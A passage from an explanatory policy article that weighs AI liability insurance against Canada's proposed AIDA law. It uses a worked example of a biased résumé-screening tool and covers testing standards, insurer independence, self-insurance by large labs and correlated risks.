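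Invented figures for the company with the résumé-screening tool show how the incentive could work. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 4% chance each year that rejected applicants will win C$2 million from the company for discrimination. The premium then has to cover at least the expected loss of C$80,000 a year. If the company corrects the tool and an independent test persuades the insurer that the chance is now 1%, the expected loss falls to C$20,000. If the insurer passes on the whole saving, the company pays C$60,000 less each year, so a correction that costs less than that is worth making for the lower premium alone.

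For this to work, the insurer must be able to tell a 4% risk from a 1% risk, which Dawson and Wahl acknowledge is difficult. There are few records of past losses from AI, so actuaries, who estimate the likelihood and cost of claims, must often rely on assumptions and substitute data. If the insurer cannot tell the two risks apart, it will charge the company the same premium before and after the correction.

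Dawson proposes better testing of AI systems. On 11 February 2026, at a panel held by techUK, a British technology trade association, he called for common evaluation methods that both assessors and insurers could use. Standards exist for managing AI within an organisation, but methods for testing the systems themselves vary between competing initiatives. In joint written answers, the panel also called for standard reporting of AI incidents, so that insurers and assessors could learn from real failures. Dawson's article with Wahl makes no specific recommendations to policymakers.

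Better tests would help only if their results predicted losses. A 2026 article in Insurance Thought Leadership, an industry publication, argues that underwriters need to know how a test result relates to the frequency and size of losses and to the risk across all of an insurer's customers. The writer had seen no public demonstration of that relationship. For the résumé company, an insurer would have to know how a gap between men's and women's scores affects the number of successful lawsuits. The article quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found current evaluation methods "not fit" for underwriting.

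The same article names Armilla in a second objection, that an evaluation is not independent if the insurer carries it out. Armilla does use outside evidence. In *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026), an interview published on 10 March, Dawson presents a partnership with the auditing company Eticas. An insurer also has a reason to assess a system's faults accurately, since it pays if they lead to claims. But this incentive is weak for harms that rarely lead to claims. For example, rejected job applicants seldom know how software ranked them, so few may sue. The insurer's expected loss could then be small even if the tool treats thousands of people unfairly.

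### Insurance and AIDA compared

Insurance would have overlapped with AIDA's duties, but it differs in whom it reaches and what anyone can do about a dangerous system.

| | AIDA, with the 2023 amendments | AI insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Companies that sell or operate high-impact systems, and developers of general-purpose systems | Nobody by law, though customers may demand proof of insurance |
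| Which harms count | Physical, psychological and economic harm to individuals, damage to their property, and biased output | Losses that the policy covers; Armilla's cover includes model errors, biased output and privacy liability |
| Who sees the evidence | The public, through a short description, and the Commissioner, through audits | The insurer and any outside assessors |
| Who can stop a system | The minister, by order; operators also had to stop a system themselves in some cases of serious harm | Only the company itself; the insurer can refuse cover or attach conditions |

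Insurance does have some advantages, because it needs no act of Parliament and an insurer can ask for tests of any system that might lead to claims. AIDA's list of high-impact uses was narrower. As Scassa told MPs, it mainly covered uses that affect people directly, such as hiring, even though industrial and manufacturing systems can also be dangerous.

Insurers may have the least influence over the largest AI developers. Dawson and Wahl note that leading AI labs may be able to self-insure by covering losses from their own funds. The labs would still have a reason to avoid losses, but no underwriter would check their systems. The amended AIDA would have required independent assessment of their general-purpose systems, whether or not they wanted insurance.

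Even companies that do buy insurance may avoid strict checks. At the techUK panel, Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute warned that this had happened with insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers found it hard to assess a company's security properly, so they relied on superficial surveys, and customers often chose the insurers that asked for least. Companies also shared less information about breaches because they feared lawsuits. But another panellist, Matthew McDermott of the consultancy Access Partnership, said cyber insurance had helped make security controls and plans for handling incidents normal practice.

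AI insurers already compete with one another. Cristian Trout, who works for one, names Armilla among several start-ups in the market. Dawson's common testing methods would partly answer Szpruch, because customers would gain less from switching if all insurers used the same tests. But insurers would have to agree to use them, and any that refused could attract customers who wanted an easier assessment.

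Another problem is that many companies may rely on the same AI model. Sue Turner of AI Governance Limited pointed out that an insurer might cover all of them without realising they share a model, and then face many claims at once. At the Mozilla Ventures event, Dawson predicted that incident response and systemic risks would be the biggest topic in 2030.

Dawson and Wahl call insurance a "parallel lever", and Dawson does not claim that insurers can replace regulators. McDermott similarly described insurance as a "third pillar" alongside regulation and voluntary standards. According to the techUK panel's written answers, insurers would probably require high-risk systems to comply with the EU's AI Act as a minimum, and might offer better terms to companies that did more.

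AIDA could have provided a similar minimum in Canada. An insurer could have asked the résumé company for the risk assessment and records that the law would have required. Without AIDA, the insurer has to decide itself what to ask for, and the company can look for an insurer that asks for less.
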